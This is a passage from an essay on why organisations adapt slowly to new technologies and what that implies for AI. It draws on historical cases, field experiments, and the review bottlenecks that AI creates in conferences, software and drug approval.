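However, the railway and the brokers also had remedies available. Whistler knew the Army's methods, and computers were already common in other industries. In cotton spinning, nobody yet knew the best layout, so even a disaster might not have produced quick reform. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of harm from the effect of a known remedy. But harm alone is not enough to bring quick reform, since Wall Street's crisis lasted about three years.

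### The problem of hindsight

People remember these cases because adaptation was slow or went badly. Even if nine technologies in ten had caused no trouble, historians could still find many such cases among the rest. These examples therefore show that long lags happen, but not how common they are.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a systematic study of how technologies spread across countries, estimates an average adoption lag of 42 years, with wide variation. Slow adoption therefore extends beyond a few famous cases. But the figure measures how long a technology took to reach a country, not how long organisations took to reorganise once they had it.

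The French study deals with hindsight better, because it compares cotton with two industries that also received new machines from Britain but did not have to reorganise. Paper makers installed the Fourdrinier machine, which mechanised one step of the process, and often rebuilt only part of the mill. Metalworks replaced charcoal with coal in similar equipment. In both industries, productivity rose fairly evenly among good and bad plants. More plants also survived than in cotton, with about 12 per cent of paper mills and 38 per cent of metalworks surviving, although the paper mills had twelve more years in which to fail than the cotton mills.

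Some technologies spread quickly because people could adopt them without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid maize, which farmers could sow without changing how they farmed, and vaccines and antibiotics, which doctors could use without reorganising medicine. These examples count against any general claim that important inventions take decades to have an effect. Long delays occur mainly with technologies that force people to make many other changes.

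### When an organisation can change quickly

Organisations can sometimes manage a large change quickly. The Army's Quartermaster's Department, which bought and moved supplies, faced a surge in work during the American invasion of Mexico in the 1840s. By 1847 it was managing a budget of about $22 million, compared with a little over $5 million a year in the mid-1850s. It supplied troops far from its depots and employed thousands of civilians just to make clothing.

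The head of the department, Thomas Jesup, boasted that it had achieved more in six months than France had in Africa in seventeen years. Historians whom Kracman cites also regard the supply operation as a success. The department had written procedures, standard forms and one person in charge of the whole operation. Many of its officers had gained experience during the war against the Seminole in Florida in the 1830s. Wall Street's brokers faced a smaller increase, but they were separate firms that depended on one another to deliver certificates on time.

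The Army's speed in Mexico depended on more than twenty years of earlier work. AT&T's experience was similar on a smaller scale. It took decades to make dial service work, but by then it had a standard plan for installing equipment, training users and moving staff, and could switch most small cities to dial in a single event. The Western Railroad got much of its preparation from engineers who had learned their methods elsewhere.

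### How far the cases apply to AI

Whether AI brings a long lag should depend on how much of the surrounding work has to change. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction from the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. A "point solution" fits into an existing task, as when AI flags suspicious payments for a bank. A "system solution" needs new arrangements around it, as when a retailer uses AI to send customers goods before they order them. The cases of maize and paper mills suggest that point solutions can spread quickly, but the cotton mills and telephone exchanges are better guides to system solutions.

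AI should avoid some of the telephone network's delay. A small town had to pay for its own switching equipment, whereas a small firm can rent the same AI model as a large one. The last firms to adopt AI therefore have less reason to wait for the technology to become affordable.

AI's rapid change may also make adaptation harder than in any of these cases. French mill owners had more than thirty years to find a good layout, during which the main types of spinning machine stayed the same. The next major type, the self-acting mule, did not spread widely until the 1840s. AI models change every few months. Some lessons, such as those about who is responsible for checking a result, should carry over from one model to the next. But a way of organising work that suits today's AI could be out of date before competitors can copy it.

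The railway is also a poor model for managing the risks of AI if following it means waiting for an accident. The collision of 1841 was obvious at once and did limited damage, and the engineer who had to respond already knew a better way to run the line. An organisation gets no such warning when nobody notices its AI's errors.

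## Why organisations change slowly

Half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt by-product coke ovens or continuous annealing lines, according to a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield. Firms can delay adoption partly because their old plant still works, as they did with electric motors. But they also pass up improvements that need hardly any new plant. Economists and organisation theorists have several explanations for this, and researchers have tested two of them in randomised experiments in Pakistan and India.

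### Changes that pay only in combination

A new technology often yields little without other changes, such as a different layout, new skills or a new way of paying staff. Economists call two changes complements if making one raises the gain from making the other. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this idea in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to model the move from mass production to flexible factories that make many products. Their model helps explain why new equipment arrived alongside new forms of organisation and more attention to quality and speed.

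Suppose a manufacturer is considering four changes: online ordering, machines that switch quickly between products, workers who can do several jobs, and smaller stocks of finished goods. Each change costs 3 a year to run. None brings in anything alone, but every pair made together brings in 4.

| Changes made | Pairs | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
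| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

If a firm tries one change, it loses 3, and its manager will probably cancel the change. Two changes still leave the firm worse off than none, but all four together gain it 12. A firm that already has all four would lose 9 by dropping one. Careful managers at both firms could therefore conclude from their own trials that they should change nothing. AT&T's difficulty with switching and billing was the same problem with two parts instead of four.

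In a later article, *Complementarities and Systems*, Milgrom and Roberts interpreted the main features of Japanese economic organisation as complements. On that view, a foreign firm that copied only one Japanese practice should have expected disappointing results.

If buying computers were all a firm had to do, a dollar's worth of them should add about a dollar to its market value. In 2002 Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang estimated that it added as much as $11.80, with a standard error of about $4, which gives a plausible range of roughly $4 to $20. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute such premiums to the training, new processes and other changes that accompany the equipment, and to the cost of disruption from installing it.

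Well-run firms may both buy more computers and have higher share prices, which would exaggerate the premium. The 2018 paper's estimates for research spending show how large this kind of distortion can be. A dollar of accumulated research was associated with $2.89 of market value in the simplest comparison, but only $1.85 once the researchers adjusted for spending on sales and administration and for lasting differences between firms. The computer figures are good evidence that something valuable usually accompanies computers, but weaker evidence that computers fail without it.

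### An investment missing from the accounts

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors attribute the productivity J-curve to the way firms account for investment. Accountants list a new machine as an asset, but they usually record only the wages when staff spend a year redesigning their work. The firm therefore looks less productive while it builds its new processes and unusually productive once it uses them.

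Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce one unit a year. Five of them spend two years redesigning its processes instead, so the firm loses ten units of output. The new processes add two units a year to the firm's output and go out of date after five years, so the firm gains ten units. Ignoring interest, the redesign exactly breaks even.

Measured productivity is units sold per member of staff. True productivity also counts the redesign, as an output while staff build it and as an input while the firm uses it up.

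| Period | Units sold | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redesign (years 1–2) | 95 | 0.95 | (95 + 5) / 100 = 1.00 |
| New processes in use (years 3–7) | 102 | 1.02 | 102 / (100 + 2) = 1.00 |

True productivity never changes in this example because the redesign only breaks even. If the new processes added six units a year and the redesign were still valued at its cost, measured productivity would rise to 1.06 and true productivity to about 1.04. In both cases, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's output has a reason to delay the redesign.

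If the redesign turns out to be useless, the 5 per cent fall was a real loss. During the dip, nobody can tell from the productivity figures whether the firm is investing or wasting its time, so it can also use the J-curve to excuse a failing project.

For a whole economy, the error depends on how fast this kind of investment is growing. With a single type of equipment, the formula in the 2018 paper comes to

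true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the total value, recorded and hidden, that firms create for each dollar of recorded investment, and s is recorded investment as a share of output. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose m is 3, s is 2 per cent, and investment grows by 30 per cent a year while the stock grows by 10 per cent. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. They overstate it later, when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock.

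The error disappears once the two grow at the same rate, even if firms never stop reorganising. If the firm in the example kept five people on redesign permanently, it would eventually sell 100 units a year again, because the older redesigns would make up for those five workers' lost output.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity would be 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004, and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017, if the hidden investment that went with software and computer hardware were counted. This implies that the official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates, when AI's contribution was still small. The method assumes that investors value hidden assets correctly, so in a stock market bubble it would count investors' optimism as investment in better processes.

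### When workers lose by a better tool

Firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year, roughly 40 per cent of the world's total. Their cutters stamp pentagons and hexagons out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a die that gets more pentagons out of each sheet (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2014). It lowers total costs by about 1 per cent, in an industry where profit margins average 8 per cent, and requires very little change to the rest of production.

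In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. They gave 18 others its value in cash, $300, and gave nothing to another 79. They expected the 35 firms to adopt it quickly and planned to study how it spread to the rest. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that had received nothing, one of the largest producers in the city, had also adopted it. It had bought 32 dies in nine purchases, so the die evidently worked.

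When the researchers asked the other owners why they had not adopted the new die, the most common answer was that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90 per cent of the firms paid purely by the piece. The die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it, so they would lose pay while the owner kept the savings. Some workers told their owners that the die did not save money. The large firm with 32 dies, by contrast, paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

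In September 2013 the researchers tested this explanation on the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 of them, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered bonuses to one cutter and one printer, since the die slightly affected printing too. The cutter would get $150 and the printer $120, about a month's wages, if they could show the owner within a month that they knew how to use the die.

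Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Of those offered the bonus, eight accepted and five then adopted the die. None of the 13 firms that got only a reminder did. If the offer had made no difference, the chance of all five adopters being in the group that received it would have been only about 2 per cent. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the research, reports that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points.

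The two bonuses came to $270 and the die would save the median firm about $493 a month, so its owner could have recovered the money in under three weeks. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either hadn't thought of paying such bonuses or found it too much trouble to change how they paid people, but they cannot tell which from their experiment. The offer also combined money with an explanation and a demonstration in front of the owner, any of which might have helped. Eight of the 13 firms still did not adopt the die, so pay was not the only obstacle.

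### Profitable practices that do not spread

In India, the obstacle seems to have been mainly a lack of knowledge. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) studied 17 textile firms, which had about 270 employees each and 28 plants in total. Consultants identified 38 practices that were standard in factories in richer countries, such as recording why machines broke down and labelling yarn by type and colour. At the start, 93 per cent of the plants that would receive the consultants' full help recorded quality defects, but only 29 per cent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of acting on what they found.

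The researchers chose 14 plants at random to receive five months of free consulting. Another six received only the first month, when the consultants diagnosed problems and wrote a detailed report. The plants with full help raised the share of practices they used from 25.6 to 63.4 per cent, while the other six gained about 12 percentage points. Quality defects fell by more than half in the main estimate. The researchers first estimated that productivity rose by 11 per cent and later revised the figure to 17 per cent.

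The changes added an estimated $230,000 to annual profits. The consulting would probably have cost a firm about $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in a little over a year. The sample was small, but weekly records from large plants made it easier to separate the effect of the new practices from ordinary ups and downs.

Many owners had never heard of some of the practices. Others thought they did not need quality control because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms. Competition put little pressure on owners, since better-managed firms found it hard to enter the industry or expand.

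The six comparison plants also knew what was wrong from the consultants' report, but they typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. At the plants with full help, a consultant attended these meetings for the first few weeks and showed managers how to run them.

The consultants offered free help to 66 firms, and only 17 agreed to take part. Most of those that refused said they did not need the help or could not spare senior managers for one day a week. Some may also have wanted to hide breaches of tax or labour rules from outsiders.

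The directors who took part were often sceptical too. They started with the easiest changes to quality and inventory, usually in one part of the factory, and went further when these produced results. Many of the practices must therefore have been useful on their own, unlike the four changes in the invented example. Complementarity makes gradual reform harder only in some kinds of work.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The plants that received full help had dropped about half of the practices they adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Managers leaving and directors having too little time were among the most common reasons for dropping a practice.

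### Firms organised around their old product

Experienced firms can also misunderstand a new technology because of what they already know. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together. A company that makes ceiling fans might have one team for motors and another for blades. The teams learn what they need to tell each other, what they can ignore and which solutions to try first. These habits save time as long as the basic design stays the same. If the company starts making portable fans, it uses much the same parts, but they affect each other in new ways. The teams may then keep discussing the wrong things.

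This happened at Kasper Instruments, which made machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers. By 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer. Contact could damage the mask, so Kasper added a setting that held the mask slightly above the wafer. The machine had to keep that gap precise and even, which depended on how the gap mechanism worked with the other parts. Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, its engineers blamed the customers' wafer processing, because processing errors had been the main cause of trouble with the old machines.

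Canon then introduced a machine with a much better gap mechanism. A team at Kasper assessed it by the criteria they used for their own machines and concluded that it was merely a copy. Canon took 67 per cent of sales of this type of machine up to 1986, compared with 8 per cent for Kasper, which left the industry in 1981.

GCA, a later market leader, also dismissed a rival machine from Nikon as a copy. Even after GCA recognised the threat, it struggled to respond because it had organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the components worked together.

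Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people and found that the industry had gone through four such changes in design, with a new entrant becoming market leader each time. This evidence is more systematic than a single famous failure, though people who explain a defeat years later may remember its causes as clearer than they were. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and several changes of top management.

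A company that adds AI to its existing work could keep judging the results by its old standards. An insurer might use AI to write claims reports faster and judge them by the standards it applied to human writers, such as spelling and length. It could then miss a new kind of error, such as when a fluent report cites a document that nobody sent.

### The case for staying the same

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that some resistance to change is useful. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done, which requires working in much the same way from day to day. As Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the theory, standard routines make an organisation's structure easier to reproduce and therefore harder to change, and attempts to change its core make it more likely to fail. A hospital, for example,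 may have to show that its doctors followed accepted treatments. If it rewrote its procedures every month, staff and inspectors would struggle to work out which version applied to a particular patient.

Frequent reorganisation can be dangerous even if each change is a good idea. Suppose every major reorganisation carries a 5 per cent risk of ruining the firm. A firm that reorganises once a year has a 77 per cent chance of surviving five years, while one that reorganises every quarter has a 36 per cent chance. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the example shows how a firm might reduce its chance of survival by revising everything each time a new AI model comes out.

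*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) proves in a formal model that the typical level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time, because selection favours those that resist structural change. The effect is stronger when organisations are intricate and their members cannot easily see how the parts connect. The result follows from the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

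The Indian experiment partly supports the argument for routines. Most of the plants had too few routines, and product quality improved when they started checking defects and stocks the same way every day. But the plants dropped many of the new practices within nine years, so writing down a routine does not guarantee that it will last.

An organisation can also survive while its outdated practices harm other people, as American employers did before workers' compensation. Hannan and Freeman defined inertia relative to how quickly an organisation's surroundings change, so a two-year cycle that was once prudent for a bank may be too slow for AI.

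### Which obstacles AI could weaken

AI could reduce the staff time needed to redesign work, since it can draft procedures, analyse defect records and write software that connects two departments. If it cut the redesign in the J-curve example from ten staff-years to five, the new processes would have to add only one unit a year, instead of two, to make up for the time spent on it. But if rapid progress in AI also made those processes obsolete after two and a half years instead of five, they would again have to add two units a year. Using AI for redesign therefore helps most with the parts of the work that will outlast the current AI model.

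AI could also spread knowledge of good practice. A factory manager can now ask a chatbot for some of the advice that the Indian plants got from consultants. Advice alone would probably bring a modest improvement, since the comparison plants received a detailed diagnosis and still left most practices unused. Directors' time would remain scarce unless they delegated more. They might, since the Indian owners gave plant managers more authority once better records made them easier to monitor.

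AI might help a company compare combinations of complementary changes before trying any of them, but several department heads would still have to agree to make those changes at the same time. AI also might not recognise a new kind of product or process. If Kasper's engineers had given an AI system their checklist, it would probably have classified Canon's machine as a copy too.

AI could make conflicts of interest worse. The Pakistani cutters risked a temporary drop in pay, and a month's wages was enough to persuade some of them. Employees who expect AI to replace them have much more to lose. They are often also the people who know how the work is actually done, so managers depend on them to report honestly whether the AI is any good.

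A company needs time to prove that a new procedure is reliable, however quickly it can redesign its work. To be 95 per cent confident that the procedure fails less than once in 1,000 cases, the company needs to see about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. A department that handles 50 cases a day would need 60 working days, or about three months. It could go faster by testing the procedure on old cases if it already knew the right answers. Otherwise, the AI developer may release a new model before the test is finished.

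## What happens when only one stage of the work speeds up

AI usually speeds up only some stages of a job. The slowest stage, the bottleneck, then limits total output. That stage is often a check by a person, such as an engineer reading new code or a referee reading a paper. Two simple formulas show why a huge gain at one stage may bring little overall benefit and can even make people wait longer.

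### Two formulas for a bottleneck

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of the total working time by a factor of s. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 40 per cent of the work ten times faster and the other 60 per cent takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56. Making that 40 per cent a hundred times faster raises the factor only to 1.66, and it cannot exceed 1.67 however fast that part becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A firm in this position gains very little by switching to a better model until it changes the rest of the work.

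The formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same. But people who can write faster often write more, and all of it may go to the same reviewer. Suppose a reviewer can handle μ cases a day and receives λ a day on average. If cases arrive at random and take randomly varying times to review, the average case spends 1/(μ − λ) days waiting and under review. The table shows this time for a reviewer who can handle ten cases a day.

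| Cases received per day (λ) | Average time per case | Average number of cases on the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Delays grow long even before the reviewer reaches full capacity, because the reviewer cannot save idle hours on a quiet day for a busy one. If 12 cases arrive each day and the reviewer can handle 10, the backlog would reach about 500 after 250 working days. Clearing it would take ten weeks even if no new cases arrived.

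The two effects can work against each other. Suppose a team writes eight changes to a program each day, and each change takes one day to write and half a day to get through review. AI then halves the writing time. If the team still writes eight changes a day, each one takes one day in total instead of one and a half. If the team writes 9.5 a day, it finishes 19 per cent more changes, but each one takes two and a half days, a day longer than before the team had AI.

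### Twice as many papers to referee

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and lists 1,665 for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper solving an important open problem without understanding the problem or the field. Submissions also rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. AI may not explain all of this growth. ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could do much of the work.

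Unlike the reviewer in the formula, a conference receives all its papers by one date and has to decide on them by another. STOC closed submissions on 2 November 2026 and will notify authors on 1 February 2027. Because decisions can't be delayed, more submissions mean less attention for each paper unless more people help. STOC's committee has 99 members, or about 17 papers per member. With 800 submissions, it would have been about eight. The real load is higher, since a paper normally needs more than one reader. Members can pass papers to outside experts, but many of them are probably busy with their own submissions.

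The extra papers may also be worse on average. STOC's high standards used to discourage researchers from submitting weak work, but authors from outside the field may not know those standards. Referees would then spend more of their time on papers they reject.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with data on how researchers use AI. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that is equivalent to doing the same work 1.2 times as fast. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or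 data collection.

Checking AI's output also takes up some of the time saved. Among scientists who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. Google, which sells AI, led the study with its subsidiary Google DeepMind and a group at MIT, so there is more reason to be careful with the reported savings than with the bottlenecks, which Google has no obvious interest in exaggerating.

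DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, gives the example of a laboratory that used to produce ten promising ideas a month and test eight of them. With AI it produces 100 ideas a month but can test only ten. The number of ideas has grown tenfold but the number of tests has risen by only 25 per cent, leaving 90 ideas untested each month.

Those 90 ideas are not necessarily a loss, because a laboratory can throw away a hypothesis, whereas a patient waiting for an operation still needs treatment. Scientists who test ten ideas out of 100 may succeed more often than when they tested eight out of ten, but only if they can tell which ideas are best before testing them. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that the study did not assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the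 scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. Some may be avoiding the bottleneck by asking questions that are easy to test, even when other questions matter more.

The bottleneck is much tighter in some fields than in others. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof at almost no cost, so AI can produce many candidate proofs and keep the ones that work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. For example, researchers have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

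Automated laboratories could help with some of these tests. DeepTech describes a $20 million project at Northwestern University that aims to make and analyse more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

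According to DeepTech, the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces correct proofs faster than people can understand them and fit them into the rest of mathematics.

### Code that reviewers have no time to read

In most software companies, a second engineer reviews each change before it is added to the product. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the number of significant lines in each change that a person submitted rose by 106 per cent in a year. The number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent, and AI agents accounted for more than 80 per cent of that growth. If both figures apply to the same kind of change, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. Meanwhile, reviewers deal with a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review.

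Other companies report similar pressure. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering managers, 45 per cent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton provide larger and more independent evidence from the records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, says their results support the claim that AI produces code faster than developers can read it.

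CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, argues that companies have also lost an earlier check. Engineers' time was expensive, so product managers used to filter ideas before anyone coded them. Now that almost anyone can turn an idea into code, reviewers have to do that filtering as well.

Overloaded reviewers may also keep the queue short by reading less carefully. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 changes in 261 software projects and found that 62 per cent of approvals contained no comment. In the same projects, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat between 2019 and 2022. Reviewers gave changes of more than 1,000 lines about a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones. In 509 cases, they approved the code faster than anyone could have read it.

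Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code they approve, so it benefits from such findings. A silent approval can also follow a careful reading, and the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change. But the figures are still a reason not to judge a company's review process by waiting times alone. A reviewer who goes from approving ten changes a day to 20 appears to have solved the problem, but the company may now have an oversight lag that doesn't show up in the queue.

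Security flaws create a similar workload for maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software. AI may find a flaw in minutes, but someone still has to confirm it, then write, test and release a fix. If a team can fix five flaws a week and AI reports 20, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year.

The team can still protect its users from the worst flaws by fixing them first. If two of the 20 weekly reports are serious and the team always drops everything else for them, the queue formula gives an average of 1/(5 − 2) weeks for a serious flaw, or less than two working days. The minor reports pile up but don't delay the serious ones. However, the team has to recognise the serious reports correctly, and sorting 20 reports a week leaves it less time to fix flaws.

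### Seven or eight years to approve a drug

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the same problem in medicine. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline of the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency. He predicts that AI will greatly increase the number of candidates and "jam or overload" the system unless regulators reform it.

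Even if no queue formed, the time taken by the other stages would limit the benefit of AI. Suppose a drug takes four and a half years to discover and seven and a half to get through the pipeline, 12 in total. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls to just under eight years, which makes the whole process about 1.5 times faster. If regulators and drug companies also halve the time in the pipeline, the total falls to 4.2 years, almost three times faster than the original 12.

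Better drugs could shorten the process without any reform, because detecting a larger effect takes fewer patients. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well may need only a quarter as many patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could also help recruit patients by searching health records for people who qualify for trials.

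Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of some current tests. For example, AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies no longer have to test it on several animal species. Regulators could then adopt such methods as soon as they work, which would reduce a legal lag but remove a separate check on the AI's predictions. If the same kind of model designs a drug and predicts that it is safe, it could make the same mistake in both tasks.

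The predicted overload is less certain than the delay. A drug spends seven to eight years in the pipeline, but that doesn't show that regulators are close to their limit. Companies also have to pay for trials, so a firm with a hundred times as many candidates will not test a hundred times as many in patients. Much of the backlog could therefore build up inside drug companies, before it reaches regulators.

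### What each remedy gives up

An organisation with an overloaded check can reduce the number of cases, increase the check's capacity or examine some cases less thoroughly. The next table applies the queue formula to a reviewer who can handle 10 cases a day but receives 12. The figures are invented.

| Response | Result | Average time per case reviewed | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
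| Limit intake | 9 cases a day arrive | 1 day | Good cases among the 3 it turns away |
| Add a second reviewer | Each receives 6 | 0.25 days | The second reviewer's other work |
| Check a random half | The reviewer reads 6 | 0.25 days | Any check on the other 6 |
| Automate part of the check | Software clears 4 and the reviewer reads 8 | 0.5 days | Protection against the software's errors |
| Ask for proof of understanding | 3 authors drop out, leaving 9 | 1 day | Good work from people who can't or won't provide the proof |

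STOC now limits each author to five submissions. Its committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new policies, and it received slightly more than 1,600. Nobody can tell how many would have come without the limit, but a limit per author does not stop the total from rising as the number of authors grows.

ICLR chose a looser cap of 20 papers per author. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded that number the year before, so this cap alone could hardly reduce total submissions. A more targeted rule allows each author only one paper on which nobody is qualified to review for the conference. About 20 per cent of ICLR's 2026 submissions were of this kind. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But many were excellent, and the rule will probably keep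 out some papers like them. ICLR admits that the rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer qualified researchers credit for work they didn't do.

Extra reviewers help most when a check is close to its limit. If a reviewer receives 9.5 cases a day, raising capacity from 10 cases a day to 11 cuts the average time a case takes from two days to about two-thirds of a day. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that developers put support and resources for review among the most useful measures. But reviewers are hard to find. ICLR notes that people new to a field may miss common mistakes, and a fast-growing field has many more newcomers than experts. Houck reports that developers would ideally spend only about 7 per cent of their time on review. A team that spent that much would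 need to spend about 21 per cent to review three times as much code with the same care.

Sampling finds frequent errors quickly but often misses rare ones. Suppose AI produces 100 cases a day and a reviewer checks ten at random. If 5 per cent of all cases contain a certain error, the reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of seeing it on the first day and a 92 per cent chance within five days. But the reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of missing a single disastrous case. Sampling therefore suits work where mistakes can be corrected afterwards, such as sorting customers' letters. It is a poor way to check drugs or changes to a bank's payment system.

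Automation works best when the software can apply a definite test, as in formal mathematics. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is significant. ICLR asks its reviewers to judge both correctness and significance, so they would still have to judge significance if software checked correctness.

The evidence on AI code review is less encouraging. Murphy-Hill found that people who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and it could hide a real benefit if the most overloaded people were also the most likely to try AI. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47 per cent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written, and only 14 per cent had clear, consistently applied standards for AI-generated code. An agent that misunderstood the task when writing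 the code may well misunderstand it again during review.

Some conferences use AI to assist reviewers without replacing them. At AISTATS 2027, authors will receive an AI review along with the human ones, according to the conference's *Call for Papers*. STOC lets reviewers use AI but expects them to evaluate each paper themselves.

STOC also asks authors to show that they understand their work. Its *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in a 20- to 30-minute video and explain the main ideas. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a person has to give the talk. The effort of making a video may discourage people from submitting papers they have barely read. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take at least 555 hours, or five to six hours per committee member, so STOC does not require reviewers to watch them.

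Murphy-Hill's developers also favoured moving some of the review burden to an earlier stage. A software team could do this by asking authors to explain a change before anyone else reads it. Requiring an explanation is easier to justify in a company, where someone will have to repair the code later, than in mathematics, where a proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it. STOC's reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so they could turn away a correct solution to a major open problem.

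## What surveys and trials show about firms using AI

Researchers who test AI on single tasks often find large gains, but most firms have so far seen little change in their overall results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 per cent of the firms used AI. More than 90 per cent reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee.

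This could be because firms are slow to adapt, since they may gain little from a tool until they reorganise their work around it. But AI may still be too unreliable for much of what firms do, in which case reorganising would not help yet.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Yotzov and colleagues counted a firm as an AI user if it had any of several technologies, from text generation to robotics. By that measure, 78 per cent of American firms used AI. The US Census Bureau asked more narrowly whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18 per cent when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function.

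The two surveys also weight firms differently. In every country except Australia, Yotzov and colleagues weighted firms by number of employees, so one large company can count for as much as hundreds of small ones. In the usual Census figure, each business counts once. Weighting the February 2024 Census answers by employment raised the share of firms using AI from 5 to 9 per cent. The finding that most firms use AI is therefore closer to showing that most workers are employed at firms that use it.

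Few of these people use AI for long. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent did not use it at all. American employees averaged about 1.8 hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption among American workers "widespread but shallow", because people in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do.

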